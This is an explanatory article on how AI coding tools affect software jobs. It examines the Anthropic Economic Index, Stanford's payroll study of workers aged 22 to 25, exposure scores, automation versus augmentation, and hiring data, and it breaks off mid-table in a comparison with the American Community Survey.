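# AI coding tools and software jobs: the Anthropic Economic Index and Stanford's study of early-career workers

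## How can AI's effect on software jobs be measured?

AI coding tools are programs, built on large language models, that write, explain and correct computer code. Two bodies of research dominate discussion of their effect on software jobs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its Economic Index since February 2025. The Index sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved, and software work was the largest use. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study first released in August 2025, follows the monthly payroll records of several million US workers. In its August 2026 revision, the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations lags well behind that of their peers in other occupations.

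Anthropic can observe how people use its tool but not what happens to anyone's job, while the Stanford economists have payroll records that don't show which workers use AI. To connect AI use and employment, researchers score every occupation's exposure to AI, then compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. A high score means that AI could do, or is doing, much of the work in an occupation, not that anyone has lost a job.

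The comparison also needs a date to separate the periods before and after AI coding tools. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, appeared in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out multi-step tasks, followed in 2025. In the Federal Reserve Board study *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) acknowledge that AI coding did not arrive on a single day. They use November 2022 as the dividing line because most managers probably became aware of the technology around then. The Stanford economists measure changes from the same month. The release dates also limit which tools can explain a change in hiring, so Claude Code could not have caused a fall in 2023.

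### An occupation as a list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a set of tasks, since a machine may take over one task but not the others. The standard list for the United States is O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor that describes roughly a thousand occupations through some 19,000 tasks. Its public site, O*NET OnLine, lists 17 tasks for software developers. One is modifying existing software to correct errors or improve performance. Others are consulting customers about a project's status, coordinating the installation of a system, supervising programmers and training users on new equipment.

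O*NET's task list may not describe a software developer's job well. Crane and Soto wanted to identify "coders", meaning workers in programming-intensive occupations, using O*NET's ratings of how important programming is in each occupation. O*NET has no such rating for software developers. When the two economists estimated one from the task list, it was fairly low because the list makes coding look like an occasional part of the job. They instead added the occupation by hand, citing what developers report doing. Their coders make up about 3.7% of US employment, and software developers are the largest group.

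### Scoring tasks by judgment

The most widely used exposure score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. For each task they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs, with no loss of quality. A task gets one of three labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model does not save that much time, as with repairing equipment by hand.
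- E1, direct exposure: the model alone is enough, as with writing or transforming text and code to instructions.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone falls short, but one can easily imagine a program built on it that would do, such as a search tool for a company's internal documents.

(A separate label for tasks that need image abilities counts as E2 in the analysis.) Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 model both applied the rubric. The score, called beta, gives an E1 task 1 point, an E2 task half a point and an E0 task nothing, and then averages over the occupation:

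β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label, with tasks that O*NET marks as core counting twice as much as supplemental ones. For example, a hypothetical occupation with four core tasks (two E1, one E2, one E0) and two supplemental tasks (one E2, one E0) has a total weight of 10. The E1 tasks contribute 4 points. E2 tasks count at half value, so the core one contributes 1 point and the supplemental one 0.5. Beta is therefore 5.5 out of 10, or 0.55. The score would be 0.40 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.70 if they counted in full.

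That spread comes entirely from the half weight, which is a convention. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer models rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a recent edition of O*NET, and adjusted the results to observed Claude use. Their index gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when E2 has half weight, but more when only direct exposure is counted. They think no data can settle how much weight to give a speed-up that depends on software nobody has built yet.

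The ratings are also old, and the individual labels are noisy. GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on about 66% of them, though their scores are closer when averaged over whole occupations. Crane and Soto point out that GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the model had to rely on the prompt's description of what such systems can do. Researchers still use the 2023 scores. The Stanford economists rank occupations by the GPT-4 version of beta and divide the ranking into quintiles, with the fifth the most exposed. Eloundou and colleagues designed beta without distinguishing between AI helping workers and replacing them, so the economists cannot use it to predict which will happen to workers in the fifth quintile.

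### Scoring tasks by use

The alternative is to count what people ask an AI system to do. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) did this for a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of the Claude chatbot in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper of the Anthropic index. Clio, an analysis tool that uses Claude to read the conversations and gives researchers only aggregated results, matched each conversation to the O*NET task that fitted it best. Because the list of nearly 20,000 tasks is too long to choose from directly, Clio works down a tree from broad groups of tasks to single ones. A task is included in the data only if at least 15 conversations from five different accounts concern it. An occupation's share of Claude use is the sum of the shares of its tasks.

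Matching a conversation to a task doesn't identify who made the request. Handa and colleagues note that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people on a diet. Similarly, a student's programming homework can be matched to the same task as a professional's work. Handa and colleagues also can't see whether anyone used the answer. Coding agents have since made tasks harder to count. Claude Code splits a piece of work into many small calls to Anthropic's API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its March index report that its method labels those calls as distinct tasks.

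A more serious problem is that Claude's users are not representative of the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. They repeated the same employment analysis with the same census survey data and task ratings, changing only the set of conversations behind the exposure score. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower with the earliest consumer data and 0.22 points lower with the latest. With enterprise data, higher exposure was instead associated with higher employment. Reweighting the Anthropic-based score to match the actual workforce removed 93% of the estimated effect. A usage score therefore partly reflects who uses a particular product, and it changes when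 the product's customers change.

### Where the two scores agree

People use language models for much less than the models could do, even in computing. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called "observed exposure", which counts a task only if it is feasible by beta and people use Claude for it enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which Claude assists a person gets half. By beta alone, 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are feasible for language models, but observed exposure was 33%. Outside computing, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Law, habit or missing software may hold such uses back, or people may be doing the task with another company's product.

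Crane and Soto identified the most exposed occupations under beta and under the original index, with each group covering about 20% of employment, and then examined the overlap between the two groups. The table gives shares of US private employment.

| | Top group on beta | Not in top group on beta |
|---|---|---|
| Top group on Claude use | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Not in top group on Claude use | 9.9% | 71.2% |

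About half of the employment in either top group is missing from the other, so a finding about "the most exposed workers" in the whole economy may depend on which list the researcher used. The choice matters much less for software. The top group includes 99.5% of coders under beta and 98.2% under the Claude data, compared with 17 to 18% of other workers. The agreement with the Claude data is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, since Crane and Soto chose to study coders partly because the index showed so much programming. But beta was not based on the index, and computer programmers remain highly exposed on scores from more recent models in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors (2026)*.

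Coders hold 3.7% of jobs, which is less than a fifth of the most exposed quintile, a group that covers 20% of employment. Results for that quintile mostly reflect other workers, so measuring AI's effect on software jobs requires separate figures for coders.

Researchers can also ask workers directly. In its June index report, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were higher than observed exposure and lower than beta, but correlated with both across occupations. The respondents already use Claude regularly, which probably raises their estimates.

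### Automation and augmentation

Exposure doesn't measure how people use the tool. Handa and colleagues therefore sorted conversations into five patterns and classed each pattern as either *automation*, in which the AI carries out the task itself, or *augmentation*, in which it works with the user.

| Pattern | Heading | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a whole task with minimal interaction | Format this documentation |
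| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task and the user reports back results | Fix this script; now it gives a different error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | User and Claude refine the work together | A good draft, but add some figures |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants to understand something | Explain how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user has Claude check finished work | Is the logic of this database query right? |

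Feedback loops are common in programming, and it is doubtful whether they belong under automation. A developer who pastes error messages back to Claude for an hour is taking part in the work, yet the hour counts as automation. In an April study of coding conversations, Anthropic (2025) said that agents blur the boundary between automation and augmentation and that the scheme would probably need extending. The categories have stayed the same, but the distinctions between them are somewhat loose. The June 2026 report's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual tone, which looks much like task iteration.

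The labels also cover only the conversation itself. Someone may rewrite Claude's answer afterwards, or hand over one tedious step of a project and do the rest themselves, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of automation can make a worker more capable. The Stanford economists use the split between automation and augmentation to test whether employment changes differently where AI mostly takes over tasks. In their 2026 revision, they call augmentation "complementary usage" because growth economists already use "augmenting" in a different technical sense.

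### Why automated tasks need not mean fewer jobs

A tool that takes over part of a developer's work may still leave the number of developers unchanged or raise it, depending on how much more software people want once it is cheaper to make.

Suppose 100 developers each finish 10 features a month, 1,000 in all, and an AI tool raises each developer's output by 50%, to 15. If demand for software grows by 20%, to 1,200 features, the work takes only 80 developers, and jobs fall by 20%. If demand grows by 80%, to 1,800 features, it takes 120 developers, and jobs rise by 20%. Jobs stay at 100 if demand grows by 50%, the same as the gain in output per developer. The exposure score is the same in all three cases because the tool and the tasks it automates are the same.

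Economists express this through the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If wages stay the same and companies pass the whole saving on to customers, the price of a feature in this example falls by a third. With a constant elasticity ε, the number of jobs is multiplied by 1.5 to the power (ε − 1), so jobs grow if ε is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Demand growth of 20% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.45, and growth of 80% to about 1.45.

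Nobody knows in advance whether the price elasticity of demand for software is above or below 1. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to respond strongly in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products around cheap code. They add that the elasticity calculation leaves out people in other occupations, who may begin to write software with AI, so demand could grow a great deal without the extra work going to coders. They therefore use employment data to measure the effect on coders, and estimate that growth in coder employment has slowed sharply since ChatGPT's release.

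A total can also hide who holds the jobs. If 30 of the original 100 developers were beginners, the 120 jobs in the favorable case might include 40 beginners or only 10. Telling these outcomes apart requires counting workers by age, as the Stanford economists do.

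## What do people use Claude for when they code?

In the first index report, from February 2025, Handa and colleagues matched 37% of conversations with Claude to tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4% of US workers. Most of these tasks involve writing, correcting or maintaining software. Across all occupations, people used Claude to augment their work in 57% of conversations and to automate it in 43%.

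Much of this concentration is particular to Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 4.2% of messages to ChatGPT concerned programming. That study classified single messages by topic, while Handa and colleagues classified whole conversations by the nearest occupational task, but this difference in method probably can't explain a ninefold gap. Claude seems to attract programmers, so the index is better evidence of how people code with AI than of how much AI use is coding.

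### The April 2025 coding study

Handa and colleagues gathered their conversations before Claude Code existed. Anthropic later compared Claude Code with the Claude.ai chatbot, using 500,000 coding interactions from April 6 to 13, 2025. The chatbot data came from free and Pro accounts. The sample excluded companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, which probably employ many professional developers.

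| Share of coding conversations | Claude Code | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| Feedback loop | 35.8% | 21.3% |
| All automation | 79% | 49% |

The 79% is the automated share of the conversations that people chose to have with Claude Code in one week. A two-minute correction to a script counts as much as an afternoon spent on a new feature, and work done without Claude isn't counted. If a developer spent 10 hours of a 40-hour week with Claude Code, in conversations of equal length, the automated ones would take up about 8 hours, or 20% of the week, and the developer would still be involved in some of them.

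Half of the interactions across the two products came from students, academics, people following tutorials and people building personal projects. Many of the users were probably not professional developers, and the figure is not a share of jobs either.

Feedback loops, in which the user reports results back to Claude, make up nearly half of the automation on Claude Code. Counting them as augmentation would lower Claude Code's automation rate from 79% to about 44%. Coding on the chatbot looks more automated than other work only because the index counts feedback loops as automation. Among chatbot conversations, they were 18.3 percentage points more common in software work than elsewhere, while directive requests were 11.2 points less common. Anthropic thought coding with AI still took a lot of human review, even where Claude did most of the work. It also expected more capable agents to need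 less input from users. If so, the work labeled as automation would involve less human work over time.

Users mostly built websites and app interfaces. JavaScript and TypeScript, the main languages of interactive websites, accounted for 31% of queries, and HTML and CSS, which set a page's structure and appearance, for another 28%. The HTML share is somewhat inflated because a Claude.ai feature uses HTML to display finished work. Python accounted for 14% and the database language SQL for 6%. Users worked on interface components in 12% of conversations and on web and mobile apps in 8%. Anthropic speculated, based on what people asked for and without any employment data, that developers who make simple applications and interfaces might face disruption sooner than those who work on the systems behind them.

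Startup work made up a larger share of Claude Code conversations than enterprise work, but the size of the gap is unclear. In the study's summary, the shares are 33% and 13%, a gap of 20 points. In the body, the enterprise share is 23.8%, which would reduce the gap to about 9 points. The 13% may be a slip, because the startup share on Claude.ai was also about 13% (nearly 20 points lower than on Claude Code, according to the body). Claude inferred the type of project from the conversation alone, and Anthropic treats these results as more preliminary than the rest.

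### Coding moves out of the chat window

Later index reports track how much of Claude's use is computer work and how people delegate to it. The table gives these figures for Claude.ai, along with the share of API traffic that is computer work. Automation and augmentation add up to less than 100% because some conversations fit neither.

| Data from | Computer work, Claude.ai | Computer work, API | Directive | Automation | Augmentation |
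|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 37% | no data | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 36% | 44% | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 46% | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Computer work's share of Claude.ai use peaked at 40% in March 2025 and then declined, mainly because people brought more schoolwork and other subjects to the chatbot. In September 2025 Anthropic noted that the number of conversations had risen in every category, including those whose shares had shrunk, so the smaller share does not mean people were using Claude less for coding.

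Coding grew as a share of API traffic. Anthropic found that by November 2025, modifying software to correct errors accounted for 10% of API records, compared with 6% of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's March 2026 index report said coding was moving from the chatbot to the API. Some of the API increase may come from how the index counts Claude Code's many small calls.

Businesses that use Claude through the API also delegate far more. In August 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of API conversations as automation and 12% as augmentation. This is partly because a company's own program sends the request, and often nobody is there to discuss the answer.

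On the Claude.ai chatbot, automation overtook augmentation in August 2025 and fell behind again three months later. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory across conversations and the ability to create files, had encouraged people to work with Claude step by step. It still saw a trend toward automation since January, but thought the August figure had overstated its speed. Three readings, each from a seven-day sample, are weak evidence for any trend. The chatbot's users may also have changed. If the developers who delegate most moved to Claude Code, the automation share on Claude.ai would fall even if nobody delegated less. These doubts also matter for the Stanford study and Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which both rely on the split between automation and augmentation.

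By the June 2026 report, computer and mathematical work had fallen to roughly 30% of use. Anthropic had also begun to classify what each conversation produces. Apps, scripts and other technical work made up about a sixth of the output from the chatbot and from Cowork, its agent for general office work. For most kinds of output, people left more of the choices to Claude in Claude Code than in the chatbot or Cowork. The gap averaged 0.37 points on a five-point scale of autonomy.

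About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of output. The clearest case is blog posts, where the median conversation took 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Stronger models explain only part of the overall gap, which was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models. The same person may therefore delegate more just by switching products.

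### Who decides what in a Claude Code session

An automation rate doesn't distinguish a developer who specifies a change in detail from one who leaves everything to Claude, because both may type a single instruction and wait. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures this difference more directly, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write), and attributed each to the user or to Claude.

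People made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. A typical session had around four exchanges, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt. The decision percentages treat all decisions equally, so choosing a system's basic design may count no more than choosing a programming language for one script. But they suggest that much of what the index calls automation involves a person who has decided what to build.

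Over the seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share for operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analyzing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Both the tasks and the users were becoming less specialized. Management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups of users outside software.

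Those newcomers did almost as well as software workers. People in software-related occupations reached "verified success" in 34% of their sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Verified success means that the user's goal was met and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. With partial success included, the rates were 89% and 88%. This gives some support to Crane and Soto's suggestion that demand for software could grow without the extra work going to coders. However, Anthropic measured success against the user's own goal, so a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses and an engineer's repair to a payment system can both count as successes, even though a company would otherwise have given only the repair to a software developer.

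Knowledge of the task made a larger difference to success than occupation did. Sessions by users whom the model rated as novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Prompts from experts also set off more than twice as many actions as prompts from novices. The rating applies to a task rather than a career, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a novice. These results therefore don't show that AI favors senior developers over junior ones. The expertise rating and the judgment of success also come from the same transcripts, so users who explain themselves well may score higher on both.

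### More code, but not as much more software

Anthropic's logs end when the session does, so they don't show how good the code was or what happened to it afterward. They also leave out work done with other companies' tools. The 2026 study excludes automated runs with no user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of Claude Code's activity.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Perhaps people still need time to review, test and approve what AI writes, or much of the extra code is of little value. Estimates of the effect on jobs depend heavily on which increase is used. To keep the number of developers level, demand for software would have to grow by 30% based on releases, but nearly triple based on coding activity.

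### Hiring at Anthropic and its customers

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), also published by Anthropic, reported that juniors made up a shrinking share of the company's technical recruits as its use of AI agents expanded. The share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Juniors' share of technical staff also fell from 21% to 14%, and openings for them dropped steeply after December 2025. Over six months, the company's software engineers increased their code commits (saved changes to a program) fivefold. Commits measure coding activity, so the gap between activity and releases applies here too.

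The shares do not show that Anthropic employs fewer junior engineers. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that the company tripled in size and hires more technical staff than before. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, but the number hired fell only if total technical hiring grew less than threefold. The number of juniors on staff would have risen if the technical workforce grew by more than half.

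There is some direct evidence that AI played a part. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to a Chinese account of the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. But a fast-growing company with many applicants might well shift toward experienced recruits for other reasons.

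Anthropic calls itself a possible leading indicator for the wider economy. Few employers have rebuilt their work around AI agents to the same extent, and Anthropic also sells Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) recounts that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing. At the time, the newspaper expected Anthropic to list on the stock market within weeks. A company in that position benefits if people believe its product is powerful enough to change whom it hires. The hiring figures may be accurate, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish and how to explain them.

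A month later, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reported on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. According to Neely's summary, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), about two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves with AI.

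Nine companies also cut back on outsourcing, including outsourced software development, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). Some of AI's effect on software work may therefore fall on contractors abroad, who don't appear in US payroll records.

The researchers chose the companies for their variety, and *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they warned against treating the sample as representative. The two-thirds figure for these customers is therefore not an estimate for US employers. Companies that pay for Claude have already decided it is worth using, and the sample did not include those that tried it and gave up. The customers' accounts of reduced hiring are hard to check because they depend on how many people each company would have hired without AI. If these accounts are right, layoff statistics would miss most of the effect, and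 the people harmed would mostly be job seekers, many of them early in their careers.

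## What happened to young developers' employment?

Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in the August 2025 version of their study that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak by July 2025. Employment of older developers did not fall in the same way. Young workers in other AI-exposed occupations also did worse, though how much worse depends heavily on the data and the comparison.

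### Counting workers from payroll records

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and count their full-time workers under 70. This sample covers 3.5 to 5 million people a month. In the 2025 version, 250,000 to 350,000 of them were aged 22 to 25. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, reaches only 23 to 48 developers of that age in a month. Its estimates for a single occupation and age group often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next.

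ADP's researchers assign each of more than 7,000 standard job titles to an occupation, and the economists then add the exposure scores. About 30% of workers have no recorded title. The 2025 versions left these workers out, while the 2026 revision assigns them their last known occupation or, if there is none, the next one on record. The economists consider their results largely insensitive to this step, but for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile, it increases the decline in employment between November 2022 and June 2026 from 8% to 12%.

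Some job titles are probably assigned to the wrong occupation. Chief executives are the largest occupation in the most exposed quintile, ahead of customer service representatives, which is hard to believe for any normal set of companies.

The sample also differs from the economy as a whole. It has few firms with under 10 employees and none founded after January 2021, so it misses any young developers who went to new startups. Employment at the sampled firms grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, twice the national rate. ADP supports the economists' lab and may review the paper to protect confidential information. Other researchers can download results by occupation but not the payroll records themselves.

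The economists measure employment in each age group relative to its level in November 2022, which they set to 1 (the 2025 versions used October 2022). The people in each group change over time. Everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 had been younger than 22 and a half in November 2022, so almost the whole group had turned over. Employment in the group can therefore fall a long way without anyone losing a job, if companies hire fewer young people as the older members leave the age group.

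### Developers compared with their older colleagues

ADP Research's *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data* (2025) reports that employment of the youngest developers in July 2025 was 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment was mostly flat among developers aged 26 to 30 and grew among those over 30. Overall demand for developers had therefore not collapsed, although cautious companies often cut junior hiring first.

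The November 2025 version of the study added two months of data and again showed a fall of nearly 20%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that figure in conference slides in January 2026, and it appears to be the latest percentage they have given for developers. Their August 2026 revision shows developer employment through June 2026 in a graph, and their lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, describes the trend only in words on a monthly dashboard. In October 2026 the dashboard reported large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older developers. The decline may therefore have begun to reach developers in their late twenties, whose employment had been flat a year earlier.

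The 20% figure is a raw decline that doesn't account for what would have happened without AI. It is also measured from the peak, which gives the largest possible fall. But the peak was close to the October 2022 starting point, so measuring from there instead would probably make little difference.

### The 19% shortfall

The result for all exposed occupations is a comparison between groups, not a count. In the whole sample, employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, slightly less than the average of 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job loss from AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the shortfall:

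0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below

For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there would have been 110 by June 2026 if their employment had kept pace with that in less exposed occupations. There were 89, which is 21 fewer, or 19% below 110. Of those 21 missing jobs, 11 are an actual decline and 10 are growth that happened only in less exposed occupations. The shortfall would therefore shrink if less exposed occupations lost jobs, even if no young developer found work.

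The two most exposed quintiles accounted for 57% of the age group's employment at the start, so their decline took about 6 percentage points off the total. Growth in the other quintiles offset most of that loss, and the total fell by only 2%. In the same exposed occupations, employment of experienced workers aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%.

The 19% figure and the 20% fall for young developers measure different things, and the 19% mostly concerns people in other jobs. The economists estimate by regression that young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile, which includes customer service representatives, accountants and receptionists, grew 19.3 percentage points less than in the least exposed quintile. Without computer occupations, the estimate is 19.0 points. Young women's employment in the most exposed quintile has also shrunk faster than young men's, by 4.5% a year against 2.5%,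 although men in that quintile are more likely to have technical jobs such as software development. The slump extends beyond software, and the 19% figure would be about the same if young developers' employment had not fallen.

### Three headlines that are not one series

Each version of the study has had a larger number in its headline.

| Version | Data through | Headline | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
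| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most and least exposed quintiles, within the same firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most and least exposed quintiles, within the same firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed quintiles and the other three, all firms together |

The first two headline figures are within-firm estimates, which remove shocks that hit a whole firm equally. The third is the shortfall, which isn't adjusted for those shocks. The shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, a smaller increase than the headline rise from 13% to 19%.

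The first two percentages also seem to overstate the decline by about two percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues based the 16% on an estimate of 15 log points, and the earlier 13% on one of 12. Log points measure relative changes on a logarithmic scale and are close to percentages when the change is small. A fall of 12 log points multiplies employment by e^(−0.12), or 0.887, which is an 11% drop. A fall of 15 log points is a 14% drop. The published figures match the conversion for a rise (e^0.12 is 1.127).

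### Fewer hires, steady pay

A group of workers can shrink because employers let more people go or hire fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone who was not on a firm's payroll the month before appears on it, and a separation when someone disappears from it. They divide each 12-month total by the headcount a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one, but a gap opened between the two in hiring. Anthropic's business customers similarly described hiring less and eliminating few jobs.

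The separation rate combines layoffs with resignations. When jobs are scarce, fewer people resign, which could hide a rise in layoffs. The economists mention a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with college degrees. In their own data, separations don't explain the gap, but some young workers may still have lost jobs because of AI.

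The economists found little difference in base pay trends between occupations more and less exposed to AI, either overall or for new hires aged 22 to 25. Employers may be slow to change salaries, or AI may raise the value of some work while lowering that of other work. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and company shares, which are largest in highly paid, exposed occupations, so employers could have cut those without it showing in the data.

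Young developers were a slight exception, because for a time their base pay grew faster than older developers' pay. If companies mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, the average for young developers would rise without anyone getting a raise. The economists also acknowledge that fewer young people may have been available for these jobs, which would raise pay and reduce hiring. In that case, lower demand would not account for all of the fall in young developers' employment.

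### Where Claude does the task itself

If AI is replacing young workers, their employment should fall most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index. For each occupation, they compared the change in employment with three measures at once: the share of related Claude use that is automation, the share that is complementary, and the total amount of use.

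Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero among workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but it was associated with growth about 2 points higher among workers over 40.

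The main version of this test uses the index's March 2025 data, which cover only Anthropic's consumer app. When the economists used later releases that include business use through the API, the automation result for the youngest workers was nearly as large, at 8 points. The March data also show fast growth in young workers' employment in occupations where AI use is most complementary, but the results from later releases are mixed.

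The economists give software as one example of an occupation where AI use is highly automated. This label is less certain for software than for most work because it depends on counting feedback loops as automation. If feedback loops were counted as complementary use, software could become an occupation where AI use is complementary but young workers' employment is falling, the opposite of the general pattern.

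Employment among young workers in the most exposed quintile also fell most in the states with the highest Claude use per worker, where it dropped by about 19%. Those states may differ in other ways, such as the size of their technology industries.

The economists suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes with experience. Recent graduates have mostly codified knowledge. To test the idea, the economists had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate 7,514 job titles on both kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the economists' instructions to the model listed programming as an example of codified knowledge, so they assumed that a young developer's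 skills are mainly of the kind AI can replace, and the results cannot confirm it.

### Comparing workers at the same firm

The within-firm estimate compares workers at the same company, for instance young developers with young warehouse workers. This guards against mistaking a firm's other problems for an effect of AI. If firms with many young workers in exposed jobs happened to lose customers after 2022 and stopped hiring altogether, employment in those jobs would fall short even if AI had no effect. The within-firm estimate was the main result in 2025, and it has since weakened. The table gives estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 relative to the least exposed quintile, in log points.

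| Data and filters | Most exposed quintile | Fourth quintile |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 version, original filters | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| 2026 version, original filters | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| 2026 version, minimal filters | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The original filters kept only firms with at least 10 workers in the age group every month and a minimum number in each quintile. The minimal filters admitted many smaller firms. The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no difference.

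With the original filters, the estimate for the most exposed quintile, which includes developers, fell by more than half and is no longer statistically significant, even though the new data cover 11 more months in which the shortfall grew. The likely cause is that the economists changed how they match occupations to exposure scores and filled in missing job titles. A result that depends this much on data cleaning is not firm. The estimate for the fourth quintile held up, but the largest occupations in that group are sales managers and general managers. If exposure to AI explained the decline, the most exposed quintile should have fallen at least as much.

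The within-firm estimate is particularly weak for software. A company whose young staff all work in highly exposed jobs has nobody to compare them with, so it contributes nothing to the result. Many small software companies probably fit that description.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, concede that this sensitivity "raises legitimate questions" about AI's role and about how far the results apply beyond their sample. They reply that the raw pattern held after the changes and that the within-firm estimates still point in the same direction. They now lead with the shortfall because, in their view, it needs no modeling choices. It avoids the choice of filters, but it still depends on how they fill in job titles and which quintiles they group together. Unlike the within-firm estimates, it also doesn't control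 for trouble at particular firms.

### Checking against a national survey

The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, covers workers at all kinds of employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to compare employment growth from 2022 to 2024 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed quintiles. In the ADP sample, growth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the survey, it was only 2.2 points lower, which is within the margin of error. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, hardly changes the result.

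The gap between the two sources is much larger in some industries than in others. The table shows this gap in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the survey's full-time employees.

| Industry group | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −1.9 (−5.9 to +2.0) |
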